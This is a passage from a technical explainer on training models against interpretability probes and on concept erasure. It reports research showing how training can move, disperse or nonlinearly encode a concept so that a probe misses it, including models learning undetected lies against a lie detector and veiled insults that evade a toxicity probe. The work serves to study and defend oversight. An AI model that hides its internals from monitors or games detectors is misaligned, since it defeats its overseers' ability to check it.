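A network can also respond by spreading the concept out. If the output is the sum of n numbers, each with its own squared penalty, every number settles at 1.2/(n + 1). With a hundred numbers, each is about 0.012, so each of the hundred probes reads almost nothing, but the sum is still 1.19. The penalties total 0.014.

A linear probe fitted afterwards on enough data can still detect a concept that training has moved or dispersed. If a later layer computes the concept as a weighted sum of the entries of h, a probe with the same weights computes the same sum, with the same noise. If the developer refits the probe at every step, it follows the concept through every linear change. Its score on toxic text can then stay low only if the layer stops carrying the concept or carries it in a form that no linear probe can read, such as the two-sign code of the previous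 section.

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda worries about retraining the probe, say every 100 steps, because this puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable" than a frozen probe does. After training against a frozen probe, one can probably still fit a new probe that works. But Nanda also expects refitting to make the training more effective.

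A commenter on the essay objects that a network that has moved a concept linearly once will probably do so again, so the first move isn't evidence that a nonlinear code will follow. This seems right for a few refits, and in the two-number example, replacing the probe only moves the code back and forth. Nanda's worry applies more to long runs in which linear escapes stop working. The same commenter suggests constantly updating the probe and differentiating through its fitting, hoping that moving the concept would then bring no benefit. That would remove the incentive for rotations, but not for nonlinear codes.

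### The same score in the reward

In reinforcement learning the model writes the texts itself. Let π(y) be the probability that it writes reply y, R(y) the reward for that reply, and s(y) the probe's score on the activations that the model computes for it. Both π and s depend on the weights. The objective is the average of R − λs over the model's own replies:

E[R − λs] = Σ π(y) · (R(y) − λs(y))

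The weights appear in two places in each product, so the product rule gives two sums:

Σ ∇π(y) · (R(y) − λs(y)) − λ Σ π(y) · ∇s(y)

Here ∇ means the gradient with respect to the weights. Because ∇log π = ∇π/π, we can replace ∇π by π∇log π and write both sums as averages:

∇E[R − λs] = E[(R − λs) · ∇log π] − λ · E[∇s]

The text term, E[(R − λs)∇log π], makes replies more or less likely according to their reward after the penalty. The activation term, −λE[∇s], lowers the probe's score for a fixed reply. For a single reply, ∇s is the same derivative as in the supervised case, p(1 − p)w passed back through the weights that compute h. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) derives this split for any cost that depends on the weights both through what the model samples and through differentiable functions.

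Standard policy gradients use only the text term. They multiply ∇log π by the reward without differentiating the reward, so they work with rewards that have no derivative, such as a passed unit test or a human rating. When developers put a probe's score in such a reward, the training code doesn't differentiate the score either. This removes the activation term, which is the only part of the gradient that would push the model toward different activations for the same text.

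A small example shows the difference. Suppose raters slightly prefer insults because they find them funny, and λ is 0.5.

| Reply | R | s | R − λs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain insult | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Polite answer | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Veiled insult that the probe misses | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

If all three replies are equally likely, the average is 0.75. The text term makes the plain insult less likely and the veiled one more likely. Changing the weights to lower the probe's score on the plain insult to 0.1, without changing any reply's probability, would raise the objective by 0.13. The activation term would push the weights in that direction, but the text term doesn't.

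Leaving out the activation term doesn't prevent evasion, because training can still favour texts with low probe scores. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, used a probe for correct arithmetic as the reward, and their model learned to raise the probe's score by changing the style of its answers while its accuracy fell.

### The same omission in KL penalties

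The same omission occurs with KL penalties. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) showed that putting an estimate of the KL divergence in the reward keeps one of the gradient's two terms and drops the other, while putting it in the loss does the reverse. In general, both placements give the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, likewise found that open-source projects often differentiate through a KL estimate in the loss, which doesn't produce the intended gradient.

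The simplest estimate, K1, is an exception. It is log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π₀ is the original model's probability, so its gradient is ∇log π(y). This gradient averages to Σπ∇log π = Σ∇π, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. Putting K1 in the reward drops only this term, so nothing is lost on average. Putting K1 in the loss keeps only this term, so the penalty just adds noise.

No such identity holds for a probe's score s, since E[∇s] is usually not zero, so moving the score from the loss to the reward changes what training optimizes. Shah and colleagues also note that, when the model trains on its own fresh samples, adding an estimate to both the reward and the loss recovers the correct gradient up to a constant factor. Doing the same with a probe's score would restore the full activation term.

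### When a frozen copy does the reading

Suppose the trained model writes a reply, and the probe then reads the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes that reply. The weights being trained affect the score only through the text. For a given reply, ∇s is zero, so the policy gradient follows the complete gradient of the objective.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT this way to reduce hallucinations. When a monitoring probe flagged a claim as probably false, the model had to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes, run on the frozen original model, scored the retractions and corrections. The researchers multiplied the probe's score by ratings of legibility and relevance, because even with a frozen model doing the scoring, the trained model could learn to write odd text that scores well. The reward probes worked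 about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, but the researchers warn that more optimization could change this.

The discussion under Nanda's essay includes the related argument that a reward model with a linear output is basically a probe on the last layer, and that developers have trained against such models without much apparent harm to interpretability. However, a reward model usually has its own weights, separate from those of the model being trained. This track record is therefore evidence about probes on a separate, frozen model, and much weaker evidence about probes on the model being trained.

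### Whether long training reaches the same place

Some researchers think that the missing activation term makes little difference, because reinforcement learning was designed to optimize goals that have no usable gradient. The internal representations belong to the same network as the policy, so training the policy can change them too. If the model ever happens to earn the reward without triggering the probe, training makes that behavior more likely. On this view, moving the penalty from the loss to the reward slows evasion but doesn't prevent it.

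The objection is right that the best solutions are the same, because E[R − λs] does not distinguish a network that evades the probe with unusual text from one that evades it with unusual activations. It is also right about rare behaviour, which long training runs have time to reinforce. In the simplest policy, with one adjustable number per reply, a reply's early growth rate is proportional to its probability, so a reply that is a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times as long to become common.

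Training doesn't follow the gradient of the whole objective. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) shows that if a continuous change of the weights leaves a function constant, the function's gradient is perpendicular to that change. The rotation of the residual stream that leaves every output unchanged also keeps log π(y) constant for every possible reply y, so ∇log π(y) has no component along the rotation. Multiplying that gradient by R − λs doesn't add one, however large λ is. The text term therefore never pushes the weights along the rotation, while the activation term generally does.

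This argument covers only changes that leave all the text exactly as it was, and it concerns the gradient, which real updates don't follow exactly. Kunin and colleagues show that steps of finite size break the conservation laws that follow from such symmetries. Adam, the most common optimizer, rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so its steps may not be perpendicular to a rotation even when the gradient is. These effects can rotate a concept, but they don't favour rotations that lower the probe's score.

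Side effects are a more serious gap. The weights that produce a reply also produce the activations that the probe reads, so an update that makes one reply more likely can change the score on another. For a small step of size η, the score on a reply y′ changes by

η · E[(R − λs) · ∇log π] · ∇s(y′)

which is rarely zero and can have either sign.

Training doesn't directly reward a weight change that lowers the probe's score as a side effect. All the replies in a batch come from the same weights, so comparing their rewards can't reveal whether slightly different weights would have scored lower. Most versions of the algorithm subtract the average reward, which cancels any drop in score that is the same for every reply. Methods that compare whole networks do select for these side effects, as when a developer trains ten models and keeps the one with the lowest probe score.

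Side effects can still reinforce themselves. Suppose that learning to write insults happens to lower the probe's score for insults. The penalty for insults then shrinks, so their net reward rises and the model writes more of them. If that lowers the score further, the cycle continues, even though no gradient passes through the probe. A frozen reader prevents this because its score on a given text can't change.

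The objection is therefore strong for evasion through text and weak for evasion through activations on the same text, except where side effects cause it. The size of those side effects has to be measured. A commenter on Nanda's essay guessed that reinforcement learning would be worse than training with gradients through the probe, because text that avoids one probe may avoid many, while a gradient through one probe mostly breaks that probe. Nanda replied that nobody yet knows how much harder it is to break a probe without gradients through it.

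### Systems whose beliefs the reward doesn't train

The same weights determine what a language model represents and what it does, which is why side effects are possible. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) considers a system that keeps the two separate. Byrnes agrees with critics that straightforwardly training language models against interpretability tools is almost certainly a very bad idea, but argues that human brains do something similar without failing in the most obvious way.

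The argument starts from compassion. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so some innate part of the brain must respond to a belief inside a learned model of the world. In Byrnes's simplified picture, beliefs and desires are in different parts of the brain. Prediction errors update the beliefs, while the reward updates the desires, which score how good each thought or plan is. A probe that reads the beliefs can influence the reward, but the reward doesn't train the beliefs, so no gradient pushes them into a form that the probe can't read.

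In terms of the derivation above, ∇s is zero for all the weights that the reward trains. Using a frozen copy also makes ∇s zero for those weights, but the copy stops learning, while the beliefs in Byrnes's system keep improving through prediction.

In a footnote added in February 2026, Byrnes concedes that the argument is oversimplified. Suppose the system already has one deceptive plan that triggers the probe and another that doesn't. The reward doesn't create the evasive plan, but if the system happens to carry it out, the reward makes the system more likely to do so again. A partly evasive plan could also earn a partial reward and lead step by step to a fully evasive one. The veiled insult is an example of this. Separating beliefs from desires protects the encoding that the probe reads, but it doesn't stop the system from choosing actions that don't trigger the probe.

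It is unclear whether current models could work this way. A commenter suggests gradient routing, which restricts which weights a training signal can change, so that rewards from a probe would change only the weights responsible for desires. But the commenter notes that language models may not have such weights, and that nobody knows how to create them without making the model less capable.

### When movement is costly

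In the two-number example, the concept could move easily because it had an alternative that added nothing to the loss. The parts of the network that use the concept can make moving it much harder. Suppose m later components all read a₁, none of them can change, and each works best when a₁ is 1.2. The loss is m(a₁ − 1.2)² + a₁², and a₁ settles at 1.2m/(m + 1). With one such component, the penalty halves the signal to 0.6. With nine, the signal falls only to 1.08. This applies when developers train only some layers and freeze the rest, and to some extent whenever many components would have to change together.

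Fixed probes outside the network are a weaker constraint, because even ten of them leave nearly all of the activation space free, and the network doesn't depend on them to function. They make evasion hard only if the network can't easily use the directions they leave uncovered.

A KL penalty applies only to the model's output, so it raises the cost of evasion through unusual text but not the cost of movement within the activations. With a reward r and a penalty of β times the KL divergence, the best possible policy is

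π(y) proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose the original model writes the veiled insult once in 10,000 replies and splits the rest evenly between the plain insult and the polite answer. The veiled insult earns 0.2 more net reward than the polite answer. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of a veiled insult relative to a polite answer by e², or about 7, so veiled insults remain at about 0.1 percent of replies, while polite answers rise to 88 percent. At β = 0.01, the factor is e²⁰, almost half a billion, and nearly every reply is a veiled insult. The two are equally common at a β of about 0.023. So a KL penalty can block rare evasive text almost completely, then fail when β is lowered over a narrow range.

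If the concept moves to a direction where other features already cause large variation, that variation acts as noise, and later layers make more errors reading the concept unless the network strengthens its signal. A linear probe fitted to the new direction faces the same signal and noise as a later layer that reads the concept linearly, so noise can't hide the concept from the probe without also obscuring it for that layer.

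The randomness of training also opposes some changes to the weights. A network can shrink an activation and enlarge the weights that read it without changing the output, as in the v₁ = 12 example. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that when weights can be rescaled this way, gradient noise drives them toward a single balanced point. A penalty that shrinks a concept's activation has to work against this drift. The drift is slow, and its speed is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The theorem covers rescaling and stretching but not pure rotations.

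### Gradients and samples

Passing a gradient through the probe and training the model on its own samples are separate choices. Wehner and Fritz's supervised method passes the gradient through the toxicity probe, but their DPO method doesn't. The gradient of the DPO loss contains ∇log π for the two replies in each pair and no ∇s, so it has no component along rotations either. Because the pairs stay fixed, DPO also can't reinforce new evasive replies that the model might produce during training, though the model can still learn whatever pattern the probe's mistakes left in the pairs.

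Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, compared two ways of training models on a lie detector's labels. They trained the detector on a model's activations and used it to label pairs of truthful and deceptive replies. A truthful reply earned 1 point, a lie that the detector caught earned −1, and a lie that it missed earned 2, so undetected lying scored highest. They then trained models on the same labelled data with DPO and with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several replies to each prompt and compares their rewards. For GRPO, a separate reward model learned to predict the points. Neither method passed gradients through the detector, but with less accurate detectors GRPO produced far more undetected lies than DPO.

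The table shows the direct pressure in each combination. Side effects through shared weights can occur in all four.

| | The model trains on given texts | The model trains on its own samples |
|---|---|---|
| **The gradient passes through the probe** | Supervised fine-tuning with the score in the loss, as in Wehner and Fritz's supervised method. Training pushes the activations on the same text away from w. | Reinforcement learning with the score in both the reward and the loss. Training favours text on which the probe reads low and also pushes the activations on the same text away from w. |
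| **No gradient passes through the probe** | DPO on pairs that a probe has ranked or labelled, as in Wehner and Fritz's other method and Cundy and Gleave's DPO runs. Training favours the preferred texts and can't reinforce evasive replies that are missing from the data. | Policy gradients with the score in the reward, as in Prasad and colleagues' work, or with rewards learned from a detector's labels, as in Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs. Training can find and reinforce new text that evades the probe, but doesn't directly reward different activations for the same text. |

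## Experiments on small networks whose features are known

The two-number example had only one concept to represent. In small trained networks, several features have to share limited space, but the networks are still simple enough to trace. Researchers generate the inputs themselves, so they know every feature in advance and can follow its contribution through each weight. In a language model, they have to estimate a concept's direction from labelled text. Experiments on small networks can establish that an effect occurs and what causes it, but not how common it is in networks with billions of weights.

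In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to stop outputting one feature and then tested whether the feature was gone. They penalized one of the network's outputs instead of a separate probe's score. This output is closely related to a probe's score because it is a linear readout of the hidden layer followed by a ReLU, but training can change the readout's weights, unlike those of a frozen probe.

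### Sixteen features in four dimensions

The network is an autoencoder, similar to the one that Elhage and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition. Its input x is a list of 16 features. Each is present with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and then takes a value between 0.2 and 1. The network computes

h = Ex, and then the output ReLU(Uh + b)

where h has only four entries. Each feature has its own column in the encoder E, which is the direction it adds to h, and its own row in the decoder U and bias in b, which compute its output.

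In the main experiments, the researchers set the encoder columns of two features, A and B, by hand, gave both a length of 0.2, and kept the encoder fixed while the decoder learned to reconstruct the input. They trained 1,500 networks, 100 at each of 15 cosines between the two columns, from 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). The columns can also become nearly opposite through training. In separate runs with trainable encoders, this happened in 13 of 240 networks when A and B were independent, and in 116 of 240 when they never occurred together.

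After this first stage, the researchers added the square of B's output to the loss. The ordinary loss averages the squared errors of 16 outputs, so the new term has 16 times the weight of B's own reconstruction error. If the correct value is t, the loss from an output y is (y − t)²/16 + y², which is smallest at y = t/17. Dividing B's output by 17 would therefore be optimal, and it wouldn't change the output's AUROC. In practice, training overshot, and B's output became exactly zero on most inputs.

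### What it costs to remove one feature and keep another

Suppose we want to delete B from h with a linear map P and leave A intact. Let u and v be unit vectors in the directions of A and B, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. The simplest map projects out v, which leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of u's squared length. That fraction is 75 percent at ρ = −0.5 and zero at ρ = −1.

A better map satisfies Pu = u and Pv = 0, so it keeps A exactly. To see what this costs, split u into a part along v and a part along a perpendicular direction s:

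u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) · s

The map P deletes the first part, so it has to rebuild all of u from the second. This requires Ps = u/√(1 − ρ²), so P stretches s by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²). The factor is 1.15 when the absolute value of the cosine is 0.5, 2.3 at 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. At 1 there is no perpendicular part, so no linear map can delete the first part and still rebuild u. P also stretches everything else that lies along s, including other features and noise.

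In 30 networks with opposite columns, projecting out B's direction raised the squared error on A from 0.020 to 0.046. A fitted LEACE eraser, a standard linear method for erasing concepts, raised it to 0.044. Training B's output towards zero left the error on A unchanged, because the encoder was fixed and each output has its own weights. So when a concept shares a direction with something the network needs, suppressing the concept's output does less damage than erasing the concept.

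Research on unlearning, which tries to make trained models forget particular knowledge, has found a similar relation. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models using the same data and the same three unlearning algorithms. Models with less entangled representations consistently forgot the target with less damage to what they were meant to keep.

### A silent output over an intact encoding

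With the encoder fixed, the penalty reduced the AUROC of B's output to 0.505 in the 100 networks with opposite columns. Samanta and colleagues then restored a single number, B's bias, to its value from before the penalty, and the AUROC rose to 0.815. In a companion set of 30 networks, the AUROC was 0.853 before the penalty, and restoring the bias brought it back to 0.820.

When only B is present, with value m, its output is ReLU(qm + b), where q is the inner product of B's decoder row and encoder column. In all 100 networks q was still positive, so a larger m still gave a larger number inside the ReLU. If q were 0.5 and b were −0.6, for example, m = 0.2 and m = 1 would give −0.5 and −0.1, and the ReLU would turn both into zero. With b = 0, the outputs would be 0.1 and 0.5, so B would be visible again.

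The recovery was only partial. At a threshold with about 1 percent false positives, the restored output detected 35.5 percent of the inputs that contained B. The other features interfere with the order of the scores, and a bias can't correct that order because it shifts all the scores equally. The columns for A and B are also opposite, so an input with A at 0.3 produces the same h as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, and no readout can tell them apart.

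As the researchers point out, keeping the encoder fixed guarantees that the encoding is preserved, so the survival of B isn't a discovery in itself. A second repair, which failed, is more informative. It replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which also gives a positive output for numbers below zero. B's output went up, and the squared error on inputs containing B fell almost as much as with the restored bias. But the AUROC was 0.159, far worse than guessing. Feature A pushes the number further below zero than B does, so the repaired output was highest when A was present alone. An investigator who checked only inputs containing B would have concluded that the feature had come back.

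The restored bias worked about equally well at all 15 cosines, with an average AUROC between 0.810 and 0.817. The overlap between A and B has little effect on whether a silenced output can recover, although it determines how much damage a linear edit does.

Two other architectures gave different results. In networks with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the penalty cut the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, so a monitor with a fixed threshold would have missed B even though its AUROC stayed at 0.85. In networks with an extra trainable layer between encoder and output, restoring the bias raised the AUROC only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before the penalty. Restoring B's output weights as well raised it to 0.688. The extra layer had also changed, so the old readout no longer matched its input.

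### When the encoder can change as well

When the encoder could change during the penalty stage, training weakened the encoding itself in networks that started with opposite columns, instead of only suppressing the output. The length of B's column shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then gave an AUROC of 0.501, and the score of a linear probe trained on h fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

The encoding shrank more when the encoder's learning rate was higher. At 1 percent of the decoder's learning rate, B's column ended with a length of 0.16 and the probe had an AUROC of 0.81. At 10 percent, the length was 0.013 and the AUROC was 0.53. Training the encoder without the penalty didn't shrink B's column on average.

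The weakened encoding still contained some information about B. A probe using boosted decision trees, which can learn nonlinear boundaries, detected B with an AUROC of 0.722, down from 0.931 before the penalty. Adding noise a tenth of the typical size of h lowered the AUROC to 0.502, compared with 0.915 under the same noise before the penalty.

The simplicity of the inputs can explain most of what the tree probe detected. About 21 percent of the inputs with B contain no other feature, and for those h is tiny but not zero. When no feature is present, h is exactly zero. A nonlinear probe can learn to separate these two cases, and doing only that would give it an AUROC of about 0.68. A linear probe can't separate them, because the tiny vectors lie in the middle of the larger ones that other features produce. Noise erases the difference between tiny and zero, and activations in language models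 are unlikely to be so free of noise and other features.

A nonlinear probe succeeded here where a retrained linear one failed, even though the encoder is a single matrix and B therefore enters h along a straight line, but very faintly. Because this pattern of results is the usual sign of a nonlinear code, the experiment also complicates the use of nonlinear probes to diagnose one.

### Why the other outputs shrink the encoding

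A further experiment showed that the shrinking does not require B's own penalty. Samanta and colleagues took the 30 networks with silenced B outputs, let the encoder change, and trained copies of each network for 5,000 steps on different parts of the loss. They trained one copy on only the other 15 outputs, a second on those same outputs with inputs where B was always zero, and a third on only B's output, with its penalty.

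| Training | Length of B's column | Linear probe | Tree probe | Tree probe with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty with fixed encoder (starting point) | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Penalty with trainable encoder | 0.0023 | 0.511 | 0.722 | 0.502 |
| Other 15 outputs only | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| Other 15 outputs only, B always zero | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

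Training only the other outputs shrank B's encoding almost as much as training on the full loss did, whereas training B's output alone left most of the encoding in place. When B was always zero, its column received no gradient and kept its length, but the linear probe still lost some accuracy because the other features' columns had moved.

The explanation is interference. All 16 features share four dimensions, so whenever B is present it disturbs the outputs for the others, and it tells the network nothing about their values. The researchers prove a theorem that puts a price on this disturbance. Let v be B's encoder column, σ² the variance of B's value, and n the number of outputs. Let C be the matrix that turns a change in h into changes in the other outputs, and H the average of CᵀC. Then

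error on the other outputs = error without B's disturbance + (σ²/n) · vᵀHv

B adds no term that reduces the error, because B is independent of the other features and its deviations from its average cancel out. In the simplest case, one other output reads v with weight c, and the extra error is c²v²σ²/n. Because this error is quadratic in v, gradient descent shrinks v exponentially, and faster in directions that the other outputs read strongly. The part of v in directions that none of them read adds no error, so it doesn't change.

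The theorem assumes that the rest of the network is constant and that B doesn't affect which ReLUs are active. Neither assumption holds exactly in the experiments, where the whole network trains at once. The theorem explains the direction of the effect, and comparing the copies shows that the effect is large in practice. If B were correlated with other features, the network could use B to compute their outputs, and training might keep part of B's encoding.

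### What interference means for a hidden concept

The null space of a probe has thousands of dimensions, but this result suggests that a network can't use all of them without disturbing its other outputs. An encoding that disturbs those outputs is under pressure to shrink. The pressure has the same form as the squared penalty in the two-number example, except that it comes from the rest of the network and acts in every direction the network reads. Hiding a concept should therefore be easiest in directions where it interferes least. Directions that nothing else reads may be scarce in a language model's residual stream, where hundreds of thousands of neurons write to a few thousand dimensions.

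This result applies most directly to leftovers, signals that no longer affect any output. Once the penalty had silenced B's output, B was of no use to the network, so nothing opposed the shrinking of its column. Further training should weaken a leftover if it disturbs other computations and training can change the weights that encode it. But the result doesn't show that hidden concepts fade in general. A concept that the network still uses lowers the task loss, so training tends to preserve its encoding, which is why the networks trained without a penalty kept B's column.

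How easily a feature comes back also depends on whether training silenced its readout or weakened its encoding. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) compare pairs of networks that have the same outputs but different hidden features in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*. They update only the output layer, with one gradient step on an input x′. The output for another input x then changes in proportion to h(x)·h(x′), the dot product of the hidden features for the two inputs. If these dot products differ between the two networks, a single step can make their outputs differ. If the networks' hidden features differed only by a rotation, the dot products would be the same and the outputs would still match after the step.

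In the autoencoder, the product for two inputs that contain only B at full strength is 0.04 with the fixed encoder and about 0.000005 with the weakened encoding. Under plain gradient descent, a new linear readout for B would therefore start learning from such examples about 7,500 times more slowly with the weakened encoding.

Samanta and colleagues used synthetic features that were independent of each other, unlike toxicity, which tends to occur together with insults and anger. They also trained a tiny transformer and found that raising a token's output bias made the token slightly more probable. As they note, this follows from simple algebra for any such model, so it isn't evidence of recovery. The loss didn't include a probe, so training didn't reward the network for making B unreadable in h. The network only had to silence an output that it could switch off, and the linear probe failed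 as a side effect.

### Small networks trained against a readout

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-layer linear model with the readout included in the loss. It works out when a penalty makes a concept drift away from the probe and when the concept resurges. It distinguishes drift from two other outcomes. Training can erase the concept from the layer, or the concept can survive only in second-order statistics, meaning in products of activations instead of their averages. The two-sign code is an example of the second outcome, since the product of the two signs gives the concept and neither sign does so alone.

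Some experimental evidence supports Nanda's worry that constantly refitting probes could favour nonlinear codes. *Toy model of activation obfuscation* reports that a small network kept using a feature that a repeatedly refitted linear probe could barely detect at one layer (AUROC 0.62). The feature became readable again in later layers, and probing several layers at once made it harder to hide.

Many people have examined a similar case from a public competition, BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*. The organisers trained a small network to predict eight yes/no features of short texts, such as whether a text mentions food. At one layer, seven of the features each have their own direction, but the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, does not. *One axis and two features*, one of the solutions, reports an AUROC of 0.487 for a linear probe on the country feature and 0.987 for a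 small nonlinear probe.

The network does use the nonlinear code. *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle submission* describes an edit that moved activations across the curved boundary between the two classes. It flipped the country prediction for 82.1 percent of the texts without a country and 99.2 percent of those with one, and it changed the other seven predictions in only about 1 percent of cases. The feature is also hidden only locally, as expected if the network has to undo the code before using it. According to *Solving the BlueDot puzzle*, a linear probe classifies the feature with 99 percent accuracy one layer earlier and 96 percent one layer later. The organisers wanted a network with this property, so the result shows that such a network can exist but gives little evidence about ordinary training.

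Solvers' attempts to build stranger encodings suggest that a feature is harder to hide when it shares a layer with other features. In *One axis and two features*, the country feature had two dimensions set aside for it. Training against a linear classifier on those dimensions lowered the feature's linear AUROC to 0.519, while a nonlinear probe still reached 0.974. *Solving the BlueDot puzzle* describes an attempt to hide sentiment in a 64-dimensional layer that all eight features shared. A linear probe on the whole layer could still read sentiment with a score of 0.93, and stronger pressure to hide it ruined the layer for the other features as well. The post attributes this to the network having spread sentiment redundantly over many dimensions. Hiding a feature in a shared layer is still possible, since BlueDot's own network hides the country feature in one of the same size.

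## Attempts to remove a concept on purpose

If a network spreads a concept over many dimensions, deleting the concept should take many edits. Researchers have tried such deletions since the late 2010s, mostly to stop text classifiers from relying on a person's gender or race. This work is called concept erasure, which means editing activations so that a specified class of classifiers can no longer predict a concept from them. The results give a rough measure of how redundantly networks store concepts, but the measure depends heavily on the deletion method.

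### Fit a probe, project out its direction, repeat

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It starts by fitting a linear classifier with weights w to predict the concept. Then it replaces every activation vector h with

h − (w·h / w·w) · w

which has no component along w, so the classifier gives every input the same score. A new classifier, fitted to the edited vectors, supplies the next direction to remove, and the process continues until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common class. Each new w is at a right angle to the earlier ones, because the edited vectors have nothing left along those. For a concept with two classes, n rounds therefore remove at most n dimensions.

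A single round is the smallest edit that makes a frozen linear probe completely useless. The later rounds show how much a retrained probe could still detect. It could detect a great deal in the first test, which used GloVe, an older collection with one fixed vector per word. Ravfogel and colleagues labelled 7,500 words as male-biased and 7,500 as female-biased, and a linear classifier told the two groups apart perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 54.4 percent after ten rounds and 49.3 percent after 35. Removing ten directions that people had chosen by hand, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", only lowered it to 80.7 percent.

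Ravfogel and colleagues also removed gender from representations of short biographies used to predict a person's profession. They used 100 rounds of removal for simple word counts, 150 for summed word vectors and 300 for BERT, a 2018 language model whose activation vectors have 768 entries. Accuracy on professions fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent with BERT and rose slightly with word counts. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions carry gender.

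### What the number of rounds measures

That conclusion is too strong. For the biographies, each round fitted its classifier to people from one profession chosen at random from 28, so 300 rounds is only about 11 per profession. The researchers also chose the number of rounds themselves. In the GloVe test, the labels came from a single direction, the difference between "he" and "she", so the other directions that predicted the labels were correlated with it, not extra copies of it.

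*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) then showed that using a single projection to remove the difference between the two classes' average vectors protects against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbs the remaining space less.

A two-dimensional example shows why INLP needs more rounds. Suppose the class means differ by (2, 2), and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 2 along the second. The best linear classifier gives more weight to the less noisy axis, so its w points along (4, 1), and its AUROC is 0.94. Projecting out that w leaves the means 1.46 apart in the remaining direction, where a new classifier still reaches an AUROC of 0.70. Projecting out (1, 1), the direction in which the means differ, leaves no difference between them, and the AUROC drops to 0.5 in one step.

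The number of rounds can also understate the number of copies. If a network keeps four equally noisy copies of a concept on four perpendicular axes, the best w and the difference between the means both point along (1, 1, 1, 1), so one round removes all four copies. The number of rounds is a poor measure of the number of copies because it mostly reflects the angle between the fitted classifiers and the difference between the means.

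### When linear erasure is exact

*LEACE* (2023) proved that a constant guess does as well as any linear predictor, under every convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean activation vector. Convex losses include the squared error and logistic loss that most probes minimize.

One half of the proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's average output over a class depends only on the class mean. With a convex loss, the average loss in a class is at least the loss at that average output. If all the class means coincide, the average output is the same for every class, so a constant does at least as well. For the other half, take logistic regression with two equally common classes and start from zero weights. Every input gets p = 0.5, and the gradient of the loss with respect to w is

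(μ₀ − μ₁)/4

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the class means. Unless the means coincide, this isn't zero, and a small step against it gives a linear probe that beats guessing.

The erasure method, also called LEACE, makes the means coincide while changing the activations as little as possible on average. For a concept with two classes, its formula reduces to

r(h) = h − δ · (w·(h − μ)) / (w·δ)

where δ is the difference between the class means, μ is the overall mean, and w is the weight vector of a probe fitted by least squares. The method measures the concept along w but subtracts it along δ, which is how it avoids the repeated rounds. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, this removes at most one direction for a two-class concept. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left a linear classifier doing better than the most common class.

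Even linear classifiers can still detect a concept in several ways when the class means are equal. Suppose every harmless reply has the value 0 along some direction, while 90 percent of toxic replies have the value 1 and the other 10 percent have −9. LEACE would change nothing because both means are already 0. But ranking replies by this value gives an AUROC of 0.9, and a threshold of 0.5 classifies 95 percent of a balanced set correctly. The theorem covers average convex loss, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that it doesn't rule out an informative AUROC.

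A concept can also remain readable within subgroups. Among nurses, women might have the value 1 along some direction and men −1, with the signs reversed among surgeons. If the groups are equally large, women and men have the same overall mean, but anyone who knows the profession can still read the gender exactly. This is the two-sign code again, with profession as one of the signs. Ravfogel and colleagues had already noticed this problem, so they fitted each classifier within one profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* formally distinguishes protection over a whole dataset from protection within each class of the main task.

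The theorem also doesn't predict how much erasing a concept will harm a network's performance. *LEACE* tested this by erasing part of speech at the input of every layer, fitting each layer's eraser only after applying the earlier ones. LLaMA-7B's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. SAL, an older linear method that can give the same guarantee, raised the loss to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 from using word frequencies alone. Two edits can therefore do equally well when tested with a linear probe but damage the network by very different amounts.

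### Erasing what nonlinear probes can read

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) uses kernels to protect against nonlinear classifiers as well. A kernel measures the similarity between two vectors, and it equals the dot product of two longer lists of numbers computed from them. For vectors with two entries, a quadratic kernel corresponds to lists of six numbers, one of which is the product of the two entries. A concept that depends on the product becomes linear in the longer list, so a linear method can erase it there. A small network then learns to map the result back to ordinary activation vectors.

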